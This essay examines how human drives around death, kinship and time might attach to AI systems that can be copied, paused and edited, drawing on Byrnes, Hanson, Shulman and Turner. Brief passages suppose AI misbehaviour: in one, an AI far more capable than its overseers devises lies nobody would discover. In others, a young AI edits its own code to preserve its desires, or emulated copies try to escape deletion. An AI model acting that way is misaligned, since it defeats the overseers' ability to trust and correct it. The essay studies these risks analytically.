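# Human drives about death, kin and time in an AI that can be copied and does not age

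## Human drives and the ways software differs from a body

People fear death, love their children, favour their relatives, get tired, get bored and eventually have had enough. Biologists trace these motives to natural selection acting on animals that have one body that ages and dies, reproduce sexually, and have a single stretch of experience that runs at one speed from birth to death. Software need not exist in that way, because an operator can copy a program, stop it, restart it from an old save or move it to a faster machine. It is unclear what human-like motives would be about in an AI.

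Suppose an AI has a human-like drive to protect its family, and its operator makes a thousand copies of it, then pauses the original for a month. When the original resumes, it might protect the people it thinks of as family, the thousand copies, or nobody. It is also unclear whether the pause harmed it. A person who spent a month in a coma could complain of a weaker body, unpaid bills and missing a child's first steps. The AI's internal state is exactly what it was before the pause, though any child it thinks of as family would still be a month older. Human intuitions about both questions are unsteady, probably because they developed in lives where neither copying nor pausing happens. A better answer requires an account of what a drive consists of.

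### A learning part and a steering part

In *Two subsystems*, Steven Byrnes (2026), a physicist who turned to AI safety research, divides the brain into two parts. The learning part makes up more than 90 per cent of it and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. Early in life its outputs are random and useless to the animal, and they improve only through learning. The steering part is the rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits come ready-made from the genome.

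Some of these circuits act alone. A dark blob expanding in the upper half of a mouse's field of view often means an incoming bird, and a brainstem circuit that detects such blobs connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. More important here, the steering part sends the learning part a reward signal, which teaches it what to pursue and what to avoid. In an example Byrnes admits is oversimplified, people and squirrels have vaguely similar learning machinery, but the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts in the autumn.

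An innate drive is a motivation that comes from a built-in reward signal. Hunger is an innate drive, since nobody has to learn that eating on an empty stomach feels good. A learned concept is an idea acquired in life, such as "debt" or "soy sauce", and it belongs to the learning part. An instrumental goal is something a person wants only as a way to get something else, as when a commuter studies the bus timetable. The same behaviour can come from an innate drive or an instrumental goal, and an observer who saw only the behaviour could not tell which. Byrnes gives the example of curiosity. An AI at the start of its training may need an innate drive to explore, whereas an experienced one trying to invent a better solar cell would look for new information because doing so has worked before.

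It is hard to explain how a drive becomes attached to a concept, since the steering part of the brain contains no representation of debt, popularity or anything else that a person has to learn. Byrnes (2026), in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, illustrates this difficulty with reproduction. A gene that made its carriers want many biological descendants ought to spread. But the genome cannot wire up that desire, because the neurons that will represent "biological descendants" acquire their meaning through learning, and the genome does not specify which neurons those will be. Some people never acquire the concept at all.

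Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of intermediary circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular steering signal from activity in the learning part, so that eventually the concept alone triggers the response. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2025) applies this to goslings. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude visual test in the gosling's brain picks out mother-like objects, and whatever passes the test trains an assessor to recognise that particular object. When this window closes, the assessor stops updating, and from then on the gosling gets reward for staying near the object it has learned. In nature that object is almost always its mother, but goslings without a mother nearby will imprint on other animals, and even on boots and boxes. Byrnes says he has not read the imprinting literature deeply enough to know whether his mechanism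 is correct, but the observation that goslings imprint on such objects does not depend on it.

Byrnes presents the whole picture as a hypothesis. He bases part of his case on the brain's wiring. The adult cerebellum has some 50 billion granule cells, whose connections look random at close range, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection. Output from randomly wired cells is useless until something downstream learns to interpret it. He also cites work suggesting that the brainstem controls newborns' movements with almost no involvement from the cortex, but warns that such studies can easily mislead. Researchers have argued for decades, for example, over whether babies who stick out their tongues at adults are imitating them. An essay in the magazine Asterisk on Byrnes's work cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of distinct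 cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, about where the theory would put the purpose-built machinery. The essay is sympathetic but calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

Byrnes himself thinks most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, would reject his view because they think the cortex contains evolved modules. This disagreement matters for AI. If human brains come with something like a ready-made notion of kin, a drive to help kin would have more of its meaning built in than Byrnes allows, and an engineer who copied the drive faithfully would have less to worry about.

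### Function, cue and learned concept

Reward cannot track survival or reproduction directly. As Asterisk points out, an animal that had to learn from those outcomes would be dead, or failing to mate, before it could learn. Selection has instead favoured rewards for intermediate things such as warmth, food and play. What triggers a drive is therefore always different from what the drive is for, and phrases like "the maternal instinct" obscure that difference.

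Any drive can be described by its function, its cue and the learned concept to which it has become attached. The function is the effect for which evolution kept the drive, such as helping relatives who carry the same genes. The cue is the signal that the drive's circuitry responds to, such as a baby's cry. The learned concept might be "my brother". In an ordinary human life, all three usually point to the same object. For example, the baby a mother hears crying carries her genes, and she thinks of it as her daughter.

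The taste for sweet things has a function, a cue and a learned concept, and these can separate. Its function is to get the animal to eat energy-dense food. The taste is present from birth, and *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, a 2025 twin study, cites the pleased faces and sucking with which newborns respond to sweetness. The cue is a molecule that fits a receptor on the tongue. The learned concept might be honey or a particular brand of cola. When the cola contains sugar, all three agree, because it tastes sweet, delivers energy and is what the drinker wants.

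Sucralose tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor*, imaged the receptor with sucralose bound to it and again with advantame, an ultra-potent sweetener from a different chemical family. Both molecules bind in a clamshell-shaped pocket and make it close from an angle of 112 degrees to 103. Most natural sweeteners bind in the same pocket, according to *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors*, a 2026 review. The receptor responds to how a molecule fits, not to whether it will provide energy, so people can want diet cola even though little energy follows its sweetness.

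The missing energy seems to have little effect on the drive, at least in children. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* (Kowalczyk and Tworowska, 2026) describes a trial that assigned 203 children aged 7 to 11 to a daily drink containing either sugar or a mixture of sucralose and another sweetener, for 18 months. The researchers found no significant difference in how full the children felt 15 minutes after drinking, although the children liked and wanted the sugared version slightly more. Kowalczyk and Tworowska consider the evidence in children limited and mixed, so this result is only suggestive.

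A body can also have a second cue that is more closely tied to a drive's function. Mice that lack taste receptors can still tell sugar from sweetener. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, traced this ability to cells in the lining of the upper intestine that signal to the brain within seconds. *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, a review from 2021, reports that when experimenters silence this pathway, mice no longer learn to prefer sugar but are still innately attracted to sweetness. The gut cue is also a proxy, because Buchanan and colleagues got the same kind of nerve response from a sugar-like compound that enters the cells as glucose does but that the body cannot use as fuel. Adding cues brings a drive closer to its function, but a substance can still trigger those cues without serving the function.

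### What software takes away

In humans, a drive's function, cue and concept stay linked in large part because of the circumstances of human life. Software differs from a body in seven ways that remove some of those circumstances.

| Fact about software | What it removes from the human situation |
|---|---|
| Copying: an operator can start any number of programs from one saved state | One body per person, and an easy answer to "which one is me?" |
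| Pausing: a program can stop for a second or a century and resume at the same point | The tie between long inactivity and harm |
| Saving and restoring: an earlier state can replace a damaged or deleted one | The finality of death |
| Running speed: faster hardware allows more thinking per hour | A pace in common with everyone else |
| No ageing: a program does not wear out with use | Bodily decline, stages of life, a deadline for having children |
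| No sexual descent: new programs come from copying, training or design | Two parents, and relatives who share some known fraction of one's genes |
| Editing: an operator can change memories, or the drives themselves | Drives that stay put whatever their owner thinks of them |

The nearest human case to a copy is an identical twin, but twins share only genes and have separate memories from the beginning. A copy also shares the original's memories up to the moment of copying, and begins to differ only after that. A program restored from a month-old save comes back without that month. Instead of the finality of death, it faces the loss of whatever happened since the last save, which might be trivial or might include everything the program cared about.

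Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking a system does. A program running at a hundred times human speed goes through a little over eight years of subjective time in thirty calendar days, while a paused program, whose speed is zero, goes through none. A deadline, a prison sentence or an absence from one's children therefore has no fixed subjective length for a program. The length depends on the program's speed, which somebody else may control.

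These differences don't make a program immortal. Hardware fails, companies close, file formats become obsolete, and every copy needs a machine, electricity and someone's permission to run. Commercial pressure can determine which of the seven an operator uses. Byrnes worries in passing that a firm that kept pausing its AI to inspect it would lose to a careless competitor running 100,000 AIs at full speed.

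Editing is the oddest entry in the table because it makes all the others defaults that a designer can change. For example, a designer could give a program a fixed lifespan, a need for rest, or two "parents" whose settings it mixes.

The three questions give different answers about who counts as family for the AI with a thousand copies. The function of protecting family was to help relatives who carry the same genes. The AI has no genes, so by function it has nobody to protect, unless shared code counts as shared genes, in which case its copies take priority over any brother. The cue might be a face, a voice or years of living together, and a copy running in another data centre may provide none of these. The concept "my family" still refers to the same people as before the copying, and all 1,001 programs have it, so a single household could end up with 1,001 protectors. The answers also differ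 for the pause. No cue of danger reached the AI during the month because it wasn't running, but the people it thinks of as its own went a month without it.

### Three kinds of system

Much then depends on how the AI came by its drives, and that differs between three kinds of system, of which only one exists.

An emulation is a hypothetical program that reproduces the working of a particular human brain. It would start with that person's steering part and learned concepts, including the names and faces they know. The economist Robin Hanson has written a detailed forecast of a society of such copies. Nobody has yet emulated even an insect's brain. In 2026 researchers released a wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, and within weeks many people had posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's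 *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source he could find, concluded that most show no full loop from sensation to movement, and wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the field's aims.

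A brain-like AI is a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does and has a reward function that its designers write. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) describes the reward function as a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they like. They might try to reproduce human affection, or they might reward a rising bank balance. Byrnes developed his account of the brain largely because he fears what a badly chosen reward function would do. Nobody has built a brain-like AI. He forecasts a superintelligent one in 5 to 25 years, but with little confidence, adding that it could take more or less time.

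Of the three kinds of AI, language models are the one that exists, and they are in everyday use. Developers train a language model first to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to act as an assistant. Asterisk notes that this is not the set-up Byrnes describes. The later training does use reward, but typically for answers that people rate highly or for code that passes its tests, and there is no counterpart to a hypothalamus that rewards food or company. A language model does have a great many concepts learned from centuries of writing about death, brothers, boredom and old age, but this doesn't establish whether it has any drives behind them. Language models are also the only one of the three kinds that operators already routinely copy, pause, restore and edit.

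## The view that drives in a copied human mind would turn to its copies

An emulation would begin with every drive its original had, because it reproduces the brain that generates them. On one view, those drives would continue in software and attach to new objects. Drives get their objects through learning, which is how a gosling can become attached to a boot, so family feeling could extend to copies. A woman who lived among thousands of copies of herself, all sharing her memories and habits, would know them better than she ever knew a sister, and might well come to treat them as family. She might also come to fear the end of everyone copied from her, rather than the end of one running program.

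Robin Hanson has described such a world in great detail, and Carl Shulman has argued for a more extreme version of it. Both rely heavily on competition between emulations, but competition can produce a world of contented copies without redirecting anyone's feelings.

### Hanson's forecast

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that emulations, or "ems", are cheap to make. He applies standard economics and other established science to questions ranging from wages to swearing. Where he has to guess, he picks either the most likely value or the one simplest to analyse, and he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He sets aside whether an emulation is conscious and whether a copy is the same person. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Hanson expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his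 key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 per cent regardless.

Hanson assumes that engineers will copy brains long before they understand them, so they won't be able to usefully rearrange an emulation's mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. He can therefore treat emulations as people. In his talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he says that emulations by definition do what the original human would do in the same situation. He also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. That no longer looks likely, since language models already do a lot of skilled work and nobody has emulated an insect. Much of his forecast depends on demand for emulated workers, which may therefore never appear, but his account of how a copied person would behave could still be right.

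Cheap copying makes emulations poor. An employer who needs a thousand programmers can copy one excellent programmer a thousand times, so wages fall to roughly what it costs to rent the hardware that runs a copy. Emulations work perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day. Hanson thinks their poverty makes them easier to predict, because poor creatures mostly do whatever keeps them alive, while predicting rich ones requires knowing a lot about what they want. But this means he often infers emulations' feelings from what they must do.

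Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan, and the loyalty he describes within clans looks like family feeling directed at copies. Members trust their clan more than people today trust their families or identical twins. The thousand most productive clans take most of the wages, and each goes by a single name, such as John. Clans act as units in finance, law, politics and wage bargaining, and a clan can advise a member by looking up how similar copies fared in the same situation. Hanson expects favouritism within clans to be a worse problem than nepotism is now, and to need strong rules against it.

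Other details of Hanson's forecast fit this view less well. Clans discourage their members from arguing or competing, prefer to have only one member at any social occasion, and bond better when members avoid meeting directly. Human affection grows partly from cues such as faces and years spent together, and emulations get those cues from their workmates. Firms copy whole teams at once, and in the largest labour markets the members of a team start together, socialise together, and retire or end together. Hanson expects most emulations to take their clan for granted and put their energy into identifying with their job and team. An emulation might then think of its clan as "my family" but feel everyday affection for a team of unrelated people.

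Hanson (1994) was less sure of the clans' loyalty in an earlier essay, *If Uploads Come First*. He thought that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. He also thought that someone with a million copies would try harder to be different from them, as he believed twins who live together do.

In his account, the drive to have children hardly turns towards copies. He compares an upload deciding whether to make a copy with a parent deciding whether to have a child, but declines to predict whether people would want copies more or less than they now want children. He calls the wish for children perhaps the hardest value to change, even though a child would be a poor investment when an adult copy can start work at once. In the later book he expects children to be rare, and the inclination to parent to weaken but not vanish. If so, many emulations would still want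 children but have little chance of having them.

### Short-lived copies and slow retirement

In Hanson's forecast, most work is done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close. A spur doesn't need to rest for the next day, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever it learns usually disappears with it. Many spurs last about an hour, a figure Hanson bases on research into mental fatigue. Fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, and rest restores it by about 1 per cent a minute. A worker therefore needs to spend roughly a tenth of the day on breaks, with not much more than an hour or two between them, so a spur with an hour-long task can finish before its first break.

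In the talk he describes a plumber who remembers twenty years of working two hours a day. In fact, a thousand copies of the plumber each did a two-hour job every day, and only one went on to the next day. The plumber remembers a life of leisure, although the copies together spent more than 99 per cent of their time at work.

The other 999 ended each day, and Hanson claims they wouldn't have seen this as death. He compares a spur to someone who takes a drug at the start of a party, knowing it will erase all memory of the evening. Towards the end of the party, that person could despair at being about to die, or could reflect that life will go on tomorrow without this memory. Hanson predicts that spurs, faced with the same choice, will take the calmer attitude, "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along". The comparison is inexact, because the party-goer has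 no double who spends the same evening somewhere else, whereas the plumber who continues was doing a different job across town. A spur that noticed this might find the comparison less comforting.

Hanson thinks an emulation that keeps running would slowly decline, even though software doesn't wear out with use. Brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become inflexible as they fit particular conditions, and he expects an emulation to lose out to younger ones within a few subjective centuries. This is an extrapolation, since no human brain has run for nearly that long. An operator could restore a save from before the decline, but the emulation would lose everything it had learned since.

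Retirement is cheap for an emulation because the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed. In an example from Slate Star Codex, a year at human speed costs $100. An emulation with $10 in savings can invest the money at 1 per cent and live on the ten cents of annual interest by running at a thousandth of human speed, experiencing about a week every twenty years. It could continue indefinitely in a stable society, but the faster society around it could collapse in what felt to the emulation like a few moments. Hanson compares retirees to ghosts. Anyone can talk to them for a price, but they know little, influence little and dwell on the past.

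Hanson doesn't seem to expect the fear of death to disappear, since he thinks emulations would pay to continue in this way. A spur loses only an hour of memories when it ends, but a retiree would lose centuries of memories that the younger copies in its clan wouldn't replace.

### Changing minds and changing populations

Hanson's remark that the calm attitude helps emulations get along doesn't explain how they come to have it. Each emulation might persuade itself to adopt it, much as people get used to night shifts. Or employers might make many copies of the people who never minded, and few of anyone else. In the 1994 essay, Hanson clearly means this second process, selection. He imagines people who could each make a copy that might earn a great deal but will probably run out of money and lose its hardware. Many would decline because they would regard that as a death. Others would think it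 not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, and Hanson expects evolution to favour them.

Suppose an ordinary woman, Anna, becomes an emulation and is copied once, in a place with no employers and no competition. If human drives turn to copies, Anna should come to care about her copy and mind her own deletion less while the copy survives. Selection gives no reason to expect any change in Anna, because it acts on populations. It could produce a world of emulations at ease with deletion even if each one felt the same as the person it was scanned from.

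Suppose that a company has scanned 1,000 people, of whom 10 regard the deletion of a short-lived copy as like forgetting an afternoon and 990 can't bear the idea. Employers double the number of copies of the ten every month and never copy the rest. After a year, 40,960 emulations accept deletion and 990 don't, so about 98 per cent of the population accepts it. The 990 are as frightened as they were on the first day, but a visitor might wrongly conclude from the percentage that the fear of death adapts readily to software.

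Hanson's best evidence that ordinary people would adapt to being copied comes from history. Foragers became farmers, farmers became industrial workers, and each group took up habits and attitudes that would have seemed strange to its ancestors. This shows that much the same innate drives can support very different lives, although Hanson thinks it took strong cultural pressure to turn foragers into farmers. But none of these people had to adapt to being one of a thousand copies of the same person, or to being a copy that is ended after a day's work.

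Selection could also act on drives that people had deliberately altered. Hanson wrote in 1994 that investors would look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values. Experimenters might also use drug-like changes or even torture, restarting from the same saved copy until something worked. He doesn't advocate this, and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

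### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) notes that people produce less when they are tired, distracted or bored, and nothing when they sleep. An operator who regularly saved an emulation's state could identify the moment when it was rested, trained and working at its best. For each short job, the operator would start a copy from that save, let it do the job and then delete it, freeing the hardware for another fresh copy. If a job needed background knowledge, one copy could learn it first, and the operator would then save that copy and run the subtasks from the new save. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

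It would also require enormous numbers of deletions, and an emulation that cared mainly about itself would rather escape. A lineage whose members accept deletion can therefore do the same work more cheaply. It can also improve faster, because its operator can teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. The operator can also test copies exhaustively for loyalty, then replace each one before experience changes its values.

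As long as an emulation can earn more than its hardware costs, somebody has a reason to make another, so wages fall and hardware prices rise until an emulation earns only enough to pay for its hardware. A lineage with even a modest advantage can then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that insist on their own survival can no longer afford to run. Shulman expects most of the population in an unregulated market to end up in what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

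He doubts that national laws could prevent this, because a country that banned superorganisms might fall behind within weeks. His most extreme example is a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. Individuals who care about their own survival would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism would replace its lost members from saved copies as soon as it had the hardware, and would treat the loss as a larger version of the deletions it routinely makes.

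None of this requires anyone's drives to change. Shulman says the source of the willingness doesn't matter, and that some people already seem to have suitable attitudes. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity matters more than personal identity. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided other copies took up her projects and commitments. Shulman's main argument is therefore about selection, and it could succeed even if Anna never felt anything for her copy.

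He does discuss what a more ordinary emulation would want. Suppose A cares only about her own future selves and is about to become two copies, B and C, whom she cares about equally. If B can later gain $10 by costing C $50, a selfish B will do it, and A would count the exchange as a loss of $40. A would therefore want to train B and C to care about each other as much as about themselves.

This gives A a reason to make her copies care about each other, but no reason to expect that they would do so unprompted. If anything, it suggests that they might not. Before the copying, A's concern for her own future covers both B and C. B inherits this concern, but B's future no longer includes C.

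Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains Shulman expects from self-sacrifice. An emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including what the copy will start with and that it will end when it can no longer pay. Such deals would select for people who accept them peacefully, though much less strongly than Shulman's argument requires. Emulations would need property law anyway, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying it between copies of the same person would cost little more.

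The contract seems least likely to bind a copy with an hour to live. That copy has no future wages to lose and won't be around to benefit from a good reputation, so the usual penalties for breaking an agreement mean little to it. It will keep the agreement only if somebody polices it, or if it already accepts its end or cares what happens to its clan.

Hanson is more convincing on the difficulty of keeping values shared. He observes that in both biology and business, values line up closely within one brain or a small team and much less within a species or a nation. An operator may not be able to hold a mind's values fixed while everything else in it learns. Copies that adapt to different jobs may come to want different things, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Constantly returning to a single save avoids this but limits the copies' skills. If one copy has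 become an expert surgeon and another an expert negotiator, there may be no way to merge them, and a lineage limited to one version has to settle for an all-rounder who is worse than the specialist at each job. Hanson concedes that workers copied from one highly trained original would cooperate a bit better than other people, but he sees no reason for that to extend to a whole civilisation.

### How much of human nature competition would leave

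Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks that selection would go much further than Hanson allows. On Econlib he objects that Hanson predicts emulations' behaviour from that of people in general, while saying that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample. Caplan argues that employers would surely pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. In a shorter Econlib post (2016), he calls it silly to discuss emulations' love lives and religion. He also asks why owners wouldn't motivate emulations with threats of pain or death, as Stalin did with his nuclear scientists. But in *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, he adds that docile slaves are more profitable, because their owners needn't spend anything on frightening them.

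In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work and are far from what motivates the most productive people. He accepts that emulations may be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today, but notes that both traits have already varied a great deal among humans. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and workers in rich countries now accept far more open ranking and dominance than most foragers or farmers would have. People today can still understand those earlier humans by analogy with themselves, and Hanson thinks they could understand emulations the same way.

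Caplan then checked claims from five pages of Hanson's book and judged 80 per cent of them wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four of these claims, including two that he thought Caplan had misread. By Hanson's count, Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63 per cent. Half of those disagreements came from Caplan's belief that emulations would have no real personalities and would form groups only on command.

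Hanson has the better evidence about ordinary workers, and complains that Caplan cites none. But an owner needs only one suitable person to make a million copies, so studies of ordinary workers don't show what that person would be like. The owner's choice would be limited at first, though. Hanson points out in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless somebody killed people to scan them, the first emulations would come from volunteers who expected decent treatment.

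In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that competition could completely eliminate what people value. He observes that human drives already fit badly with maximising reproduction. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but few men do. Selection has been slow to correct this mismatch because human generations are long, whereas a population of uploads might double in days.

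Bostrom describes one future in which uploads are still conscious but humour, love, games, art and parenting are rare or gone, because endless repetitive work pays better. In another, uploads hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules, buying arithmetic from one supplier and personal decisions from another. Uploads who preferred to do their own thinking would be like people who grow their own vegetables, and would gradually lose out to those who used the modules. The result might be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious.

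Bostrom considers whether play might survive as a display of fitness, like a peacock's tail. He doubts it, since many such displays serve sexual selection and an auditor might certify an upload's abilities more efficiently. Those who kept their pleasures might survive, but as a tiny share of the population, like the 990 frightened emulations. If evolution took this course by default, Bostrom thinks only a single worldwide authority could protect them, because a country that subsidised them would fall behind its rivals. He claims only that nobody has good grounds to be confident that evolution won't take this course.

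How far competition could change emulated minds depends partly on how easy they are to alter. Hanson thinks the brain's complexity would protect them. Emulations might lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting, but they would be unlikely to completely lose a major human capacity. Alexander is more worried, and points out in Slate Star Codex that a high enough dose of an existing antidepressant can already suppress sexual desire. An employer might add permanent stimulants, or take control of an emulation's reward centres so that it only ever wanted to work. If Byrnes is right that innate rewards come from circuits in less than a tenth of the brain, an employer might be able to do this while understanding very little of the rest.

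## The view that engineered human drives may attach to the wrong things

An employer who tampered with an emulation's reward circuits would be altering drives that already worked. The designers of a brain-like AI would have to write its reward function from scratch. Some researchers think it should be close to the human one.

David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly made the hopeful case for this in 2017. They argued that if an AI imitated the essential computations of human thought, people could reason about its behaviour by analogy with their own, which they couldn't safely do with other kinds of AI. They also thought that such an AI might need basic drives towards social interaction to become intelligent. If so, its designers would have to include these drives anyway, and could build on them to make it friendly.

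Byrnes gives a reason to believe the claim about intelligence. A system driven only by curiosity could study clouds or the arrangement of pebbles forever and never learn language. An innate interest in faces and voices would direct its curiosity toward people.

Jilk and his colleagues suggested raising the AI in a loving human family, but only after engineers had worked out human social instincts and installed them. Affection alone wouldn't be enough. Byrnes notes that stories of people lovingly raising wolves and chimpanzees from birth often end in terrible injuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that children respond to kindness because evolution built that response into them, and that an AI's designers would have to build it in too.

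Even if an AI has the right instincts, raising it in a family may be impractical. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI might run a thousand times faster than a person, fitting about twenty years of experience into a week, and no parent could keep up. He suggests playing it sped-up videos of people instead. He also mentions that ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour, and engineers would then merge what the copies had learned.

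One of the four authors no longer considers their argument adequate. This author now says that human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer and that humans behave well partly because of a social setting that an AI wouldn't share.

### Inside and outside the human range

In a chapter of his introduction to brain-like AI, revised in January 2026, Byrnes distinguishes two arguments for expecting an AI with human social instincts to behave well. The easy argument is that the AI falls within the human range in every respect, so whatever is true of people is true of it. The hard argument requires a theory of how innate drives and life experience combine to produce a person's values, which Byrnes says would fill a textbook that nobody has written. With that theory, designers could work out which features of the drives and the upbringing matter, and choose them accordingly.

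He thinks only the hard argument is available, because an AI will almost certainly fall outside the human range in some way. It probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community. Engineers probably won't copy human instincts completely either, and he suggests they can realistically hope to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that produces 80 per cent of the behaviour. The AI might also have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain could hold, and he doesn't know whether greater intelligence would change its motives. He sees no obvious link between the two in humans. The mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley were both brilliant, but he considers Shockley a bad person and Noether, as far as he can tell, a good one.

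Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, adds that human social instincts have always come with a human body, a human culture and human speed. He doesn't mention copying or the absence of ageing, but the same reasoning applies to them. Everyone psychologists have studied had one body and was getting older. Their research covers how people treat a brother or a rival, but it includes no one whose rival had all the same memories until a few days earlier.

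Carefully raising an AI like a human child might not help for long. Byrnes points out that a brain-like AI would keep learning after its designers released it, much as grown children who move to a distant city often drop their parents' habits for ones that suit them better. By the same logic, an AI raised as an only child might come to feel differently about family once its owner made a thousand copies of it. Byrnes does think childhood matters somewhat, since an AI might do something irreversible while still young, or edit its own code to preserve the desires it grew up with.

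The two drives Byrnes most wants to give an AI are Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. With Sympathy Reward, a person gets reward from thinking that a friend is happy, and the opposite from thinking that the friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend is thinking about that person, so it makes people want their friends to like and admire them. Byrnes worries that the good behaviour it produces may depend on some chance of being caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed, but an AI far more capable than the people around it could devise lies that nobody would ever discover. He also notes that people take pride in their honesty when nobody is watching. He concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set them up in the right way. The missing theory would have to explain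 how to do that.

Copying creates another problem for Approval Reward, though Byrnes doesn't raise it. An AI that wanted friends to admire it could turn to a thousand copies of itself, which would share its tastes and think at its speed. It might then have little reason to care what humans thought of it.

### Why a designer cannot simply reward "status", "death" or "kin"

Designers would face the same difficulty that keeps the genome from wiring in a wish for biological descendants. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner compares the genome to engineers who want an AI to value trees. The trained AI will have a concept of trees somewhere in its network, but the engineers can't write a reward for that concept before training because they don't know where it will be or what form it will take. Turner argues that the genome likewise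 can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes a person afraid, or circuits that respond to thoughts about family or someone's higher status. But the retina's cells develop in predictable places, so the genome could wire them to a crude detector that produces reward at the sight of a cute face.

Turner argues against the idea that the brain always stores its concept of a person in about the same place, which the genome can wire up. People born blind develop very different functional areas, so a circuit that checked the usual place would miss the concept in them. If such a circuit made people care about one another, people born blind should care less. Turner put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting concepts of this kind at about 8 per cent, and later lowered it to 3. These figures are guesses, but the argument from blindness is good.

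Byrnes applies similar reasoning to status, which he thinks is too abstract to be an innate goal. In his account, Approval Reward makes people seek status, but it also makes them claim credit, avoid blame, enforce norms and feel pride in themselves. These can conflict, as when someone stands up for a principle while expecting everyone to scorn them for it. An engineer who copied the drive could not get the desire for status without the rest.

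No sense organ detects death or kinship. Human senses instead detect cues such as pain, loud noises, sudden movement, steep drops, and familiar faces and voices. These cues may be missing in software, since deleting a program need not cause it any pain and a copy may have no face.

Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks evolution did find a way to attach drives to learned concepts. In what he calls proxy matching, a crude innate detector guides the brain to a learned concept, which then takes over from the detector, as in Byrnes's account of imprinting in goslings. Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, considers the idea very much on the right track. Cannell suggests that the brain uses familiarity as a proxy for kinship, and that it could measure familiarity by how much of its circuitry it devotes to modelling a given person.

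Turner objects that imprinting relies on things an animal can see or hear, so it doesn't show that the genome can find an abstract idea. He can't think of a plausible detector for "this person is cheating me". Cannell accepts that proxy matching is reliable only when an animal's early surroundings are normal. That concession may matter more to a designer than the disagreement, since little about an AI's early surroundings is likely to be normal.

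A commenter on Turner's essay raises a different objection, arguing that the genome already connects the idea of danger to the body's fear response. Long before animals had a cortex, evolution had built control systems in the body for hunger, danger and reproduction. The cortex learned partly by predicting signals from those systems, so just thinking about a threatening stranger with a weapon triggers the older chemical fear response. Turner agrees that his essay should have discussed this, but asks for evidence that such connections extend to abstract concepts. If the commenter is right, engineers would have to do more than copy a reward function. An AI without a body would lack the signals that connect human drives to human ideas, so engineers might have to simulate something like a racing heart.

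Unlike evolution, engineers can look inside a trained system. Cannell suggests finding the circuits that one AI uses to represent other agents and using them as detectors in the next. Byrnes thinks this is worth trying but may not work. Even if it did, engineers would still have to decide what a drive should attach to. For example, a concept of death learned from human books doesn't settle whether deleting one copy out of a thousand counts as death.

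### Whom the social drives would apply to

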